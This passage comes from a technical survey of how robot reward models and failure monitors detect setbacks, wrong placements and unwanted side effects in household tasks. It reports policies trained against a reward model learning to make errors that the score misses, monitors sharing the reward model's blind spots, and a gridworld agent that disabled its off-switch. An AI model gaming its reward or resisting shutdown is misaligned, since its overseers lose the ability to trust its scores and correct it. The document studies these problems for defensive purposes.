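No evaluator tracked setbacks reliably, but they failed in different ways. RoboReward's score did not change in 73% of the steps because its five grades are too coarse to capture most changes. The scores of most specialized models fluctuated, and the median model indicated a loss in a quarter of the steps where the robot was making progress. The general-purpose models that scored whole sequences indicated a loss in only 2% to 4% of steps.

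### Wrong placements

About half of the falls in the benchmark came at the end of a failed attempt, and another 41% followed a drop or a failed release. Only 54 falls, or 3%, followed a placement at the wrong destination, but these were the hardest to detect. Unlike a drop, which looks like a setback in any task, a wrong placement looks like success unless the evaluator checks the destination against the instruction.

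When the general-purpose models compared pairs of frames, they detected between 4% and 35% of the wrong placements, depending on the model. With whole sequences, they detected at most 6%. Each of these rates was at most four percentage points above the rate at which the same model indicated losses in general, so the models were hardly responding to the wrong destination. In the video of the wrong basket, Claude Opus 5.5's score rose to full progress. Specialized models did somewhat better. Robometer's detection rate was 19 points above its general rate, but no specialized model detected more than half of the wrong placements.

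Fifty-four is a small number, but the result fits the experiment in which training against Robometer made a robot open the wrong drawer more often. This kind of error also matters more in a kitchen than its 3% share suggests. A robot that puts the pills in the bin by mistake still grasps them smoothly, releases them cleanly and leaves the counter clearer.

Detecting falls well doesn't guarantee accurate final scores either. Liang and colleagues checked how many of 34 failed attempts, each with a broken constraint or no real effect, received a final score typical of a completed attempt. The share was 6% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 9% for Robometer, but 50% for VLAC-Cut, the specialized model that detected falls best. VLAC-Cut also detected only 15% of the moments when the robot lost something it had already achieved, compared with 55% for Robometer. Those moments come from just seven attempts, so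 the difference may not be reliable.

### Hidden views and abstention

None of the 27 evaluators could report that it lacked the evidence for a judgement. The benchmark includes 22 videos that show nothing of the task. When the general-purpose models compared pairs of frames from these videos, six of the seven still answered "closer" in 55% to 99% of the steps. When they scored whole sequences, their scores hardly changed. A flat score is more sensible, but an owner couldn't tell whether it came from a blocked camera or a stuck robot.

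Part of this result comes from the prompts. The prompt for pairs required the model to choose a direction even when the evidence was ambiguous, and the prompt for sequences required a number for every frame. A general-purpose model might do better if the prompt allowed it to abstain, but the benchmark did not test this. The specialized models cannot abstain because they always return a score. ProgressLM, a reward model that was not tested, can answer that a question is unanswerable, but it does so when the video doesn't match a reference demonstration, not when something blocks the camera.

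More camera views help detect failures. When GPT-6.1 Sol compared pairs of frames, using three synchronized views instead of one raised its F1 on falls (a combined measure of precision and recall) from 0.35 to 0.51. Five specialized models with separate inputs for each camera did better with a partly blocked main view and two other views than with a single clear view. Since many robots already have cameras on the head and wrists, this may be one of the cheaper improvements. It won't help when an object is hidden from every camera, such as a glass that has rolled behind the toaster.

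### Training on real mistakes

If scores keep rising because the training labels rise, better labels should help. *Yuheng* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of the same network, one trained on labels based on elapsed time and the other on labels for what the robot had accomplished, including in failed attempts. The second version's error per frame was about half that of the first.

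To use the Yuheng model, a developer takes a few key frames from one successful demonstration and gives each a progress value. Yuheng then places any new frame on that scale. It scores each frame without the rest of the video, so the video's length can't influence the result. But it also has no memory of earlier frames, so it may not detect whether the robot has already wiped the counter. Its labels came from general-purpose multimodal models, so it may share their weaknesses, such as failing to notice when an object is in the wrong place.

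Wang and colleagues' dataset, ReSTEP, contains 3,156 recordings of one type of robot turning parcels label side up or scanning and storing medicine bottles. In 263 of them, the robot or its operator makes a mistake and then recovers, and human annotators marked the frames in which each mistake happens.

During a marked mistake, the progress label falls as fast as it had been rising, but not below zero. For instance, if the label was rising by 0.001 per frame and a mistake lasts 60 frames (two seconds), it falls by 0.06. The drop therefore depends on how long the mistake lasts, not on how much damage it does. A wine glass that shatters in half a second would lower the label less than a towel that takes two seconds to slip off the table.

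The team's own model, REMORA, does have a memory. It predicts a probability for each of 201 levels of progress instead of a single value. Suppose a shirt looks the same before the first fold and after a fold has come undone, so that 0.3 and 0.9 are both plausible. An average of 0.6 would be wrong in either case. REMORA instead picks the plausible value closest to its previous estimate. On the bottle task, this gave an average error of 0.033, compared with 0.060 when taking the median. The same rule could delay an alarm, because if a nearly finished fold collapses and 0.9 still looks slightly plausible, REMORA will stay near 0.9.

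SARM, trained on the same labels, had an average error of 0.035 on that task and ranked the moments of an attempt slightly better than REMORA did. REMORA's clearest advantage was its much steadier scores, which matter for a monitor that reacts to sudden drops. The bottle test set had only 25 recordings with mistakes, and the parcel test set had only one. Every recording in ReSTEP ends in success, so it doesn't test how the scores behave when the robot never recovers.

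### Monitors inside the policy

A monitor can detect failures without judging the video. *SAFE* (2025) describes a detector that uses the policy's internal features, the long lists of numbers that the policy network computes just before it chooses a movement. The paper reports that in some simulated tasks, these numbers look alike whenever the policy is failing, even from one task to another.

SAFE's simpler version is a small network $g$ that converts the features $e_\tau$ at each time step into a number. A function $\sigma$ squeezes that number to between 0 and 1, and the failure score at time $t$ is the running total:

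$$s_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \sigma(g(e_\tau))$$

To train the detector, people only need to mark each rollout as a success or a failure. Training then pushes the detector's totals up for failures and down for successes. The detector adds less than a millisecond per step and can raise an alarm before anything has visibly gone wrong. In one simulated benchmark, it predicted 40% of the failures after the first time step.

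#### The conformal threshold

SAFE raises an alarm when the failure score exceeds a threshold, which it sets by a method called conformal prediction. In a simplified version with one fixed threshold, an engineer runs the robot until it has succeeded 99 times and records the highest failure score from each successful rollout. The threshold is the 90th smallest of these 99 scores. If the next successful rollout comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top ten, so the chance of a false alarm is 10%.

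The actual threshold changes over the course of a rollout:

$$\delta_t = \mu_t + h_t$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the average score of successful rollouts at time $t$, and $h_t$ is a margin large enough that a new successful rollout stays below the threshold throughout with probability $1-\alpha$. The developer chooses $\alpha$, which was 10% in the example.

This guarantee covers only false alarms during successful rollouts. A monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it, so it does not ensure that any failures are detected. It also does not mean that an alarm is 90% likely to be right. Suppose a robot succeeds in 95 of 100 attempts, and the monitor detects four of the five failures. With $\alpha$ at 10%, there will also be about 9.5 false alarms, so only about 30% of the alarms are real.

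#### Why a new home can break the guarantee

The argument about the 100 places works only if the new rollout comes from the same conditions as the 99 earlier ones. In a home the robot's makers have never seen, the lighting, furniture and laundry differ, and the failure scores may shift with them. For example, if a crumpled heap makes good folds take longer, the running total may exceed a threshold based on quicker folds. The false-alarm rate could then be 40% instead of 10%. The scores might instead shift down, causing fewer false alarms but more missed failures.

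*SAFE* shows this happening with new tasks. When the researchers set the threshold on familiar tasks and tested it on unfamiliar ones, three of five benchmarks had more false alarms than the guarantee allows. Detection also got worse. On a real arm, with 13 tasks that included unfolding a cloth, SAFE's AUROC was 0.87 for new attempts at familiar tasks and 0.64 for unfamiliar tasks (guessing gives 0.5). The arm was tested in one laboratory, and moving to a home would change the surroundings as well as the tasks.

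A maker could recalibrate the detector in each home, but that requires many successful attempts there, and someone has to confirm that they succeeded. The maker also has to retrain the detector after every policy update, because the update changes the features.

### Checking each step with a separate model

A separate monitor that judges images doesn't depend on the policy's features. In *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) trained a VLM with eight billion parameters to check a robot's plans and actions. Before the robot moves, Guardian checks whether the plan fits the instruction. After each step, it judges whether the step succeeded by comparing images from before and after. It writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. If it finds a failure, the robot makes a new plan or tries the step again.

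Checking the plan is attractive for household chores because it happens before any damage. If the plan for clearing the counter includes "put the pills in the bin", Guardian can reject the plan before the robot moves the pills. But it will only do so if it classifies that step as wrong, and the instruction doesn't mention the pills.

The team automatically generated more than 36,000 training examples from a simulator and from recordings of a real robot. In the simulator, a script made the gripper miss, stay open, take the wrong object or put it in the wrong place. For the recordings, the team changed the instruction or replaced the final image with the first, so that nothing seemed to have happened.

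On three sets of real-world tests that were not part of its training, Guardian judged between 77% and 86% of the completed steps correctly. It scored lowest, 77%, on the set that the team recorded with a policy acting on its own. GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model without this training, also scored 77% on that set, but scored six points lower than Guardian on the other two. Training on artificial failures therefore helped on those two sets, but not on the one whose failures were most like those of a robot at work.

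Guardian uses only images from before and after a step, so it can miss anything that leaves no trace in the final image. It also can't stop an arm in mid-swing, and it can detect a broken glass only after the step is over.

### Letting the score decide when to ask for help

Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2026), in *Reward-DAgger*, used Robometer to decide when a robot should ask a person to take over. They left Robometer's weights unchanged and applied two rules to its progress score. One looks for sudden drops over the last 75 time steps and the other for stalls over the last 225. The robot asks for help if

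$$\big(\rho_{75} < -0.9 \ \text{ and } \ \Delta \ge 0.05\big) \quad \text{or} \quad \rho_{225} < 0$$

Here $\rho$ is the rank correlation between score and time over the given number of steps, and $\Delta$ is how far the score has fallen from its highest point in the last 75 steps. The condition on $\Delta$ is necessary because a correlation shows only direction, so a score that slid from 0.500 to 0.499 could have a correlation of −1. The second rule applies when the score has, if anything, drifted down over 225 steps, for instance because the robot keeps missing the same sleeve.

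Once the robot asks for help, a person steers it to the end of the attempt, and the policy then learns from these corrections. The team ran two rounds of this on four real tasks and tested the policy 20 times at each stage. Success rose from 65% to 80% for stacking blocks, from 20% to 40% for putting a marker in a cup, from 35% to 45% for moving bread from a toaster to a bowl, and from 75% to 90% for taking a towel and a screwdriver out of a basket. With 20 tests per stage, any one of these gains could be partly luck, but success rose on all four tasks. The team had chosen the settings in simulation and did not adjust them for the real robot.

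In four simulated tasks, the best settings gave a balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes left alone) of at least 0.96. On RRM-Bench-1K, Robometer detected about a quarter of setbacks and raised far more false alarms, but the two results are hard to compare directly because the tests measured different things. For RRM-Bench-1K, Liang and colleagues checked whether the score fell in the right second, and they interpolated Robometer's curve from only eight frames per video. In the simulated tasks, Li and colleagues checked whether an attempt would fail at all, and a failing robot often gives many seconds of evidence.

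The simulated tasks may also make detection too easy. *SAFE* notes that in the same benchmark, an attempt ends as soon as the robot succeeds, while a failed attempt always runs until the time limit. A detector that only measured elapsed time could therefore separate successes from failures perfectly by waiting until the limit. Li and colleagues deal with this partly by reporting how early the alarms came. Reward-DAgger needed 30% to 45% of the time limit on average, depending on the task, to reach a balanced accuracy of 0.95.

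The team acknowledges that the method reacts only after a failure is evident, and that a stall may last several seconds before the robot asks for help. This delay is acceptable when a shirt keeps slipping, but it limits the method's use where mistakes are hard to undo. Neither rule responds if the robot puts the carton in the wrong place and the score keeps rising.

### Can the reward model also be the monitor?

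In the training recipe from Robometer's developers, Liang and colleagues, one model both supplies the reward and decides when an attempt is over. This is convenient because the developer already has the model and it accepts any instruction. In one experiment, success rose from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes, and people only had to reset the scene. But if the model mistakes a failure for a success, the robot gets its reward and the attempt ends as a success, with no separate check to catch the mistake.

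The risk of missing a failure is greatest when the score used to train a policy is also used to monitor it in a home. Training tends to remove the failures that lower the score, but it leaves the others and can make them more common.

Suppose a robot fails in 100 of 1,000 attempts. It drops something in 80 of these, and the model detects 90% of the drops. It puts something in the wrong place in the other 20, and the model detects 5% of these errors. As a monitor, the model detects 72 + 1 = 73 of the 100 failures. The developer then trains the policy against the same model. Drops fall to 20 per 1,000 attempts, but wrong placements rise to 40, much as wrong-object failures did in the drawer experiment. The monitor now detects 18 + 2 = 20 of the 60 failures. Alarms have fallen from 73 to 20, so the robot looks much safer, but undetected failures have risen from 27 to 40.

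Reward-DAgger largely avoids this problem, because the policy learns from human corrections and is not trained to raise the score. Li and colleagues say they use the score this way because a policy trained to raise it could exploit it. The method still has a milder version of the same weakness, since people correct only the failures that trigger a request for help. Failures that don't will probably make up a growing share of those that remain.

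A second model helps only if it makes different mistakes. If a reward model and a monitor each miss 30% of failures and their errors are unrelated, both will miss only 9%. That share rises to 30% if they are the same model, and is likely to be somewhere in between for two different reward models. Most evaluators in RRM-Bench-1K had trouble with broken constraints, and many reward models learn mainly from successful demonstrations. Some, such as Robometer and the smaller version of Yuheng, start from the same VLM. Two models that use the same camera will also both miss anything the robot's arm hides from it.

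A good monitor should use evidence that the reward model doesn't have, such as the policy's internal features, the force on the gripper or another camera. It also needs labels that don't come from the reward model. If a developer trains a monitor such as SAFE on the reward model's labels, the monitor will learn to treat failures that the reward model missed as successes. Human labels avoid this, and people reject some unsafe behaviour that reward models score highly.

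Developers can measure how far the blind spots overlap by running the trained policy, asking people to label its failures without seeing the scores, and counting how many the monitor detects. Testing the monitor on failures from before training would overestimate its detection rate, because those include many easily detected failures that training later removed.

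## Specifying which side effects are acceptable

The instruction "wipe the counter" specifies what a robot should change but gives almost no information about what it should leave alone. Someone has to define which side effects are acceptable, through the reward, the monitor's training labels or a set of rules. At present, developers mostly rely on the reward model to learn this standard from videos in which little goes wrong.

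### What present reward models do about side effects

*Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) tested whether three reward models rank a robot's attempts as people do. The human ratings came from RoboArena, a shared scheme for testing robot policies at several sites. The ratings covered 723 tasks with two to six attempts each, and an evaluator scored every attempt from 0 to 100. The models were ReWiND, which learns from successful demonstrations and artificial negative examples; GVL, which runs on GPT-5; and Dopamine, a vision-language model fine-tuned on progress labels that also receives a picture of the finished task.

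The team added up each model's scores over an attempt, then measured how often the totals ranked two attempts as the evaluator did. Guessing would give 0.5. Agreement was between 0.72 and 0.77 for picking up and placing objects. It fell to the low or mid 0.6s for pouring and for turning objects to a new position, and to between 0.52 and 0.62 for tool use, such as wiping a whiteboard.

The harder categories are small, with 47 tool tasks and 30 pouring tasks, compared with 427 for picking and placing. Adding up scores also favours longer attempts unless every video has the same number of frames, so the comparison method may explain some of the disagreement. Evaluators gave low scores for clumsy or unfinished work as well as for damage.

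Two videos give more direct evidence about side effects. In one, a robot was told to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three scores kept rising. In the other, a robot pouring nuts from a cup spilled some beside the plate, and the scores from GVL and ReWiND also kept rising. The lid instruction mentioned the bowl, so missing information can't explain the scoring error in that video. I would expect the scores to be no more reliable for a wine glass that the instruction doesn't mention.

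Tian and colleagues then gave GVL examples of failure, which it can use without retraining. Written descriptions of common mistakes made little difference. Adding video of real failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking and pushing, where failures are easy to see. For pouring and tool use, the model also needed a score for each moment of the failed attempt, and accuracy then improved by about 10%.

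Nobody had labelled those moments, so the team had GVL score each pair of attempts ten times and kept a set of scores that ranked the pair as the human evaluator had. The scores for the worse attempt became the example. With such an example, GVL's score fell sharply when a robot dropped a wiper. But the descriptions of failure came from evaluators' comments on the same tasks the team tested. A robot given a new request in a new kitchen may have no such example.

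The paper answers four objections:

- VLMs have already seen plenty of accidents on the web. Tian and colleagues reply that web video rarely shows robots, and rarely comes with a human judgement of which behaviour to penalise.
- The models may lack evidence, such as force, touch and sound. The reply is that people judged these attempts accurately without those signals. That works for a lid and a bowl, but not for a leak behind a cupboard, which a person watching the video would miss too.
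- Developers could measure the model's uncertainty instead of collecting failures. But a model that has only seen good behaviour offers no way to work out how often it wrongly approves bad behaviour.
- Engineers could write checkable rules and skip the learned reward. Tian and colleagues accept that rules are easier to debug, but say they have been hard to extend to the full variety of the world. They expect the two to complement each other.

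More failure data would help a reward model recognize a spill. It wouldn't settle which changes a particular household minds.

### Four kinds of side effect in one kitchen

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the standard example of this problem. If a robot earns reward only for moving a box across a room, it will probably knock over a vase of water in its way. An objective that covers only one part of the world implicitly gives no value to the rest. A designer can add a penalty for knocking over the vase, but not for everything else the robot might disrupt.

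A slightly more complicated example shows where the proposed solutions differ. The owner asks the robot to make an omelette and clean the counter. The counter holds an egg next to a mug, a vase on a sticky patch, and a crumpled receipt with a phone number written on it. While reaching for the bin under the sink, the robot bumps a drainpipe, which starts to drip behind the back panel, where no camera can see it.

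| Effect | Kind | What the specification must achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Cracking the egg | Necessary | The robot does it, because there is no omelette otherwise |
| Moving the vase to wipe beneath it | Tolerable | The robot may do it, and puts the vase back |
| Cracking the mug, starting the leak | Forbidden | The robot avoids it even at some cost to the task |
| Throwing away the receipt | Permitted only after asking | The robot keeps it until someone answers |

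When an owner asks a robot for a dish that requires cracking an egg, the cracked egg is part of the request and a cracked mug is a side effect, but a general penalty on change applies to both. The robot can't tell them apart by its movement either, since much the same squeeze can crack the egg or the mug.

Tolerable effects need their own category because, as *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) points out, some side effects are unavoidable. For example, wiping a counter leaves it damp for a while. The same paper describes a side effect that designers could hardly have listed in advance, in which a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing the mess around the house.

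### Penalising lost options

The crudest general remedy is to penalise any difference from the room's starting state. Amodei and colleagues saw the flaw: the robot would resist changes made by everyone else too. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split such penalties into a baseline, meaning a state to compare the room with, and a measure of deviation from it. Their measure is the average loss of reachability:

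$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\ 0\big)$$

Here $s_t$ is the current state, $s'_t$ is the baseline state and $|S|$ is the number of possible states. In the simplest case, $R(x; y)$ is 1 if the robot can get from $x$ to $y$ and 0 if it can't. The robot's reward is the task reward minus $\beta$ times this penalty.

A simplified kitchen can be described by four yes-or-no facts: the egg is whole, the mug is whole, the vase is in its place, and the receipt is in the house. That makes 16 states, all reachable at the start. Cracking the mug rules out the eight states with a whole mug, so the penalty is 8/16 = 0.5. The penalty for cracking the egg is also 0.5. Moving the vase has no penalty, because the robot can move it back.

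The penalty is therefore the same for breaking the egg as for breaking the mug, and the task reward has to distinguish them. Suppose the omelette is worth 10 and swinging the arm through the mug saves time worth 0.1. If everything is whole at the start, any $\beta$ between 0.2 and 20 makes the robot break the egg for the omelette and avoid the mug. The paper makes the same argument, without numbers, about a vase and an omelette.

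The receipt is a harder case. Once the rubbish collection has taken it, the penalty is 0.5, but the penalty for a worthless receipt would be the same, and removing either leaves the counter equally tidy. No value of $\beta$ would therefore make the robot keep the receipt that matters and throw away the worthless one. The leak incurs no penalty unless someone included the drainpipe among the facts.

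#### What to compare the room with

Using the starting state as the baseline can also make a robot interfere with what people are doing. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a sushi restaurant where a belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. A robot with this baseline takes the dish off the belt, because the customer can't undo eating it. A household robot might stop a child from eating the last biscuit for the same reason.

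Comparing with a world in which the robot never acted avoids this problem but can lead the robot to undo its own work. Suppose a robot earns a reward for saving a vase from falling off the end of a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken without the robot, so the intact vase counts as a deviation, and the robot can reduce the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt after collecting the reward.

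The proposed remedy compares each action with doing nothing for that one step. It also projects both alternatives forward, since a vase on a moving belt is still intact when the robot lets go but may break later. The projection would cover a drip behind a panel only if the robot's model of the kitchen predicted it. Doing nothing can also cause harm. Amodei and colleagues mention a robot that stops while carrying a heavy box, and a robot that stops while a pan is on a hot stove could also cause harm.

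#### Attainable utility

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced reachable states with achievable goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_n$, which need not resemble what anyone wants. The penalty for action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

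$Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is the most reward the robot could still collect under $R_i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. Training divides this penalty by the sum of the $Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)$, multiplies it by $\lambda$, and subtracts the result from the reward.

Suppose the robot has one auxiliary reward for washing the mug and another for sweeping the floor, each worth 10. Cracking the mug removes 10 of the total of 20, so at the paper's usual $\lambda$ of 0.67, the robot loses about 0.34 (0.67 × 10/20). That is more than the 0.1 it saves by being careless. A similar penalty for breaking the egg wouldn't stop the robot from making the omelette.

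Because the penalty uses an absolute value, it counts gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues wanted this because a robot that avoids its own shutdown keeps more options open, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it. They tested the penalty in gridworlds, small simulated worlds in which objects occupy squares, and found that five random auxiliary rewards were enough to prevent side effects. But the version that learned without a model of its world still disabled an off-switch, because the shutdown it prevented was two steps away.

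I think the larger problem for a home is that both penalties measure the robot's options, while the owner cares about their own. A robot whose other goals never involve pills may lose few options by throwing a box of them away. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) came closer to what people need by rewarding the robot for remaining able to carry out possible future tasks. They exclude tasks that would have become impossible anyway, so the robot has no reason to stop someone from eating the last biscuit. A household could add "bring me that phone number" to the list of tasks, but only if somebody thought of it. This work also used gridworlds.

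*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on the attainable-utility penalty to oversee AI systems in general. Recent robot work mostly uses explicit penalties for damage and contact instead.

### Learning from how people left the home

A home already contains evidence about what its residents want. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, reason that if people have walked around a vase for years and it is still whole, they probably care about it. Their method looks for the preferences $\theta$ that best explain the state $s_0$ in which the robot finds the room:

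$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{pasts ending in } s_0} p(\text{past} \mid \theta)$$

The sum runs over everything the residents might have done beforehand. The robot then adds the inferred reward to the one the designer specified.

Suppose residents who didn't care about the mug had a 60% chance of breaking it by now, and residents who did care had a 5% chance. Finding it whole then multiplies the odds that they care by 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4. A box with four eggs missing is evidence in the other direction, because it suggests that people here use eggs up. In a similar test in the paper, the robot saw that one battery was gone and a toy train was running, and it learned to fit the next battery. Penalties on irreversible change discouraged the robot from using the battery.

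The method fails when a vase is somewhere nobody would have walked. The vase would be intact whether or not people cared about it, so the robot learned nothing about their preferences from it and broke it. The robot also can't learn whether people want to keep a receipt that arrived this morning, but if a receipt is still there after a month of wiping, someone probably left it there on purpose.

The method is also an awkward fit for cleaning, because it assumes that the present state reflects people's wishes, and people ask for a clean counter because they don't like its present state. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the inferred reward tends to favour doing nothing, so they combine it with a reward for the task. They also assumed that the robot knew how its world worked and had hand-written features such as "number of broken vases". *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner,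 Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced the hand-written features with learned ones and recovered a simulated robot's movement skill from a single state, which is still far short of working out why a receipt is on the counter.

### Treating the reward as incomplete evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, start from the designer. A written reward shows what the designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind, and little about others. If $\tilde{w}$ is the reward the designer wrote, $w^*$ the one the designer meant and $\tilde{M}$ the training environment, then

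$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\Big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[\text{true reward of the behaviour that } \tilde{w} \text{ produces in } \tilde{M}\big]\Big)$$

Designers tend to choose rewards that work well in training, and $\beta$ represents how reliably they do so. The robot can work backwards from the chosen reward to a range of rewards the designer might have meant. In the paper's example, the designer trains a robot on grass and dirt and never considers lava. Rewards that penalise lava and rewards that ignore it would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the robot treats both as possible. If it plans cautiously, it goes around the lava.

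This handles the egg and the mug rather well. If training included omelettes, a designer who objected to broken eggs is unlikely to have chosen a reward that led to them. If no mug broke in training, the penalty for breaking one is unknown, so a cautious robot avoids it. The designer may have meant throwing away the receipt to score +1 for clearing litter or −10 for discarding something important. If the two are equally likely, throwing it away scores −4.5 on average and −10 at worst, compared with 0 for leaving it, so the robot should leave it or ask.

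A robot that avoids everything absent from its training may not finish the omelette in a home its makers have never seen, because much there will be unfamiliar. The method also doesn't help with a leak the robot can't observe. It was developed for rewards defined by a list of weights, but with a learned reward model, the designer's choices include the training videos and their labels, and it is much harder to infer from these what the designer wanted.

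### Separate limits on costs

A developer who knows which effects to forbid can keep them out of the task reward altogether. Constrained reinforcement learning gives each kind of harm its own cost $c_i$ and limit $b_i$:

$$\max_\pi\ J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{c_i}(\pi) \le b_i \ \text{ for every } i$$

$J_r$ is the policy's expected total reward and $J_{c_i}$ is its expected total cost. During training, each cost has a penalty weight that rises while the policy exceeds the limit and can fall once the policy complies.

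*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied this to simulated household robots that find and fetch objects. Each breach added 1 to the cost. The team built hazards into the scenes, including tight corners, obstacles that drop out of view, fragile items crowded together, objects balanced near an edge and dangerous equipment such as lit stoves. The table shows the success rate and the average cost per attempt.

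| Task | Trained for success alone | Fixed penalty for breaches | Cost limit (SafeVLA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2%, cost 12.4 | 75.0%, cost 4.8 | 86.5%, cost 1.9 |
| Pick it up | 91.2%, cost 7.1 | 91.8%, cost 7.5 | 92.8%, cost 0.4 |
| Find and fetch it | 60.5%, cost 43.4 | 45.0%, cost 18.2 | 63.7%, cost 8.1 |

Across the three tasks, costs fell by 83.58% compared with training for success alone, without reducing success. When Zhang and colleagues trained in simple rooms without the staged hazards, the cost of finding an object rose from 1.9 to 5.0. The trained policy also kept costs low on tasks it couldn't complete, averaging 2.2 against 71.7 for the version trained for success alone. This is valuable in a home, where the robot will often face requests beyond its ability. The team reported that a real robot avoided obstacles in a pick-up task, but gave no success or cost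 figures for it.

Separate limits fit the kitchen categories better than a single penalty. The egg needs no limit, moving the vase can have a generous one, and cracking a mug can have one near zero. But each limit applies to an average, so a limit of 0.01 allows a policy to crack a mug in one attempt in a hundred. Checking such a limit also takes many trials: 300 attempts without a cracked mug are still compatible with a true rate of 1%. SafeVLA set its limits at 20% of the cost the success-only version had settled at. This is a sensible engineering target, but it isn't based on what a family would accept.

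#### Work since SafeVLA

Later projects have changed the source of the costs and how the limits work. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses a world model to estimate collision risk, so the policy can make its mistakes in predicted video. *ShieldVLA* (2026) trains a network to estimate whether the robot can still stay out of unsafe states. Training maximizes the task reward while the robot can do so, and favours recovery near the boundary. (This is also called reachability, but it concerns avoiding danger, not keeping options open.) On five benchmarks, ShieldVLA cut safety costs by 57% on average compared with SafeVLA and raised the success rate by 0.13.

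ShieldVLA gets its safety scores from a VLM with a written rubric, so people don't have to label every step. Given what Tian and colleagues found about the lid and the bowl, I would first want to see those scores tested on real collisions. *VLSA* (2025) raises a different objection, that training with costs makes a breach less likely but doesn't rule it out. It adds a layer that enforces explicit constraints while the robot is running. This layer can keep the arm away from the mug if it has the mug's position, but the risk to a receipt isn't a matter of distance.

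#### Pricing damage directly

Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieVerse*, compute costs from simulated physics. Every object starts with a health of 100. The simulator combines the forces of impact and squeezing into a load $\varepsilon$, and the object loses

$$d_{\text{mech}} = \Lambda \max(\varepsilon - E,\ 0)$$

where $E$ is the load it can bear and $\Lambda$ sets how fast damage grows beyond that. Similar formulas cover heat and liquid. If a mug can bear a load of 20 and loses 2 points for each unit above that, a load of 30 lowers its health to 80. The training reward is then the task reward minus a weight times all the damage in that step.

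A policy trained on ordinary demonstrations completed a counter-wiping task every time, but only 35% of its attempts were safe, meaning that every object kept a health above 95. Adding the damage penalty raised safe success from 20% to 100% in a task that involved moving a cup of water. The team also removed demonstrations with damage from the training data and tested the resulting policy on a real arm in 20 trials of shelving and pouring. It behaved unsafely in 15% of them, compared with 75% for a policy whose demonstrators had worked without damage feedback. The policies received the objects' positions directly, which is easier than working from camera images.

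This is the first of these methods that can cover the leak. The simulator counts the liquid touching each object, even outside the cameras' view, so training can penalise bumping the pipe if the simulated pipe can leak. A real kitchen has no such count, and a moisture sensor under the sink would be more useful there than a better reward model.

Measuring damage only partly solves the other cases. People have to set $E$ and $\Lambda$ by hand for each object, for example to exempt an egg used in an omelette but not one still in the box. Measuring damage also misses the loss of a receipt thrown in the bin, because the receipt is still intact.

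### Rules in logic and in words

Temporal logic is a notation for rules about what must hold over time. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeVLA-Bench*, use it to check recordings from simulators. An object that the task doesn't involve may move at most 5 mm, for example, and a robot may tilt what it carries by at most 15°. If $d(t)$ is how far the vase has moved, in millimetres, the first rule and its margin are

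$$\mathbf{G}\,\big(d(t) \le 5\big), \qquad \rho = \min_t\,\big(5 - d(t)\big)$$

$\mathbf{G}$ means "always". A negative margin is a breach, so a vase that moved 80 mm has a margin of −75.

A flat ban like this would forbid wiping beneath the vase. It resembles the rule against moving unnamed objects that earlier ruined training on the drawer task. Fan and colleagues avoid some such conflicts by switching a rule off where the task requires the effect: a robot may tilt a bottle to put it in a wine rack. But their system switches the rule off for the whole attempt, so it could miss a careless tilt on the way to the rack. Temporal logic allows something more precise for the vase:

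$$\mathbf{G}\,\big(d(t) > 5 \ \Rightarrow\ \mathbf{F}_{[0,120]}\; d(t) \le 5\big)$$

$\mathbf{F}_{[0,120]}$ means "at some point in the next 120 seconds", so the robot may move the vase but has to put it back within two minutes. A separate limit on force or tilt can forbid breaking it in the meantime.

To enforce a rule that the robot must put things back, a reward model needs memory of where they were. *LEAF* (2026) includes tasks in which the robot must leave a turntable exactly as it found it, or return a box that it displaced while lifting the ketchup. Only the images from the start show the original positions, so a reward model that scores the last few frames cannot check whether the robot restored them.

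Fan and colleagues found that between 38% and 56% of successful runs in their simulated kitchens broke at least one rule, depending on the policy. Not all of these breaches would bother an owner, since few people would notice a plate that had moved 6 mm. Stating the threshold for a breach at least lets the owner disagree with it. *RoboPRO* (2026) likewise counts significant changes to objects outside the task, along with the force between the arm and its surroundings.

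A no-go zone is the simplest rule. *Failing Gracefully* (2026) calls it a naive solution because it limits where the robot can work. If the zone surrounds a vase, for example, the robot can't clean the sticky patch under the vase.

#### Written constitutions

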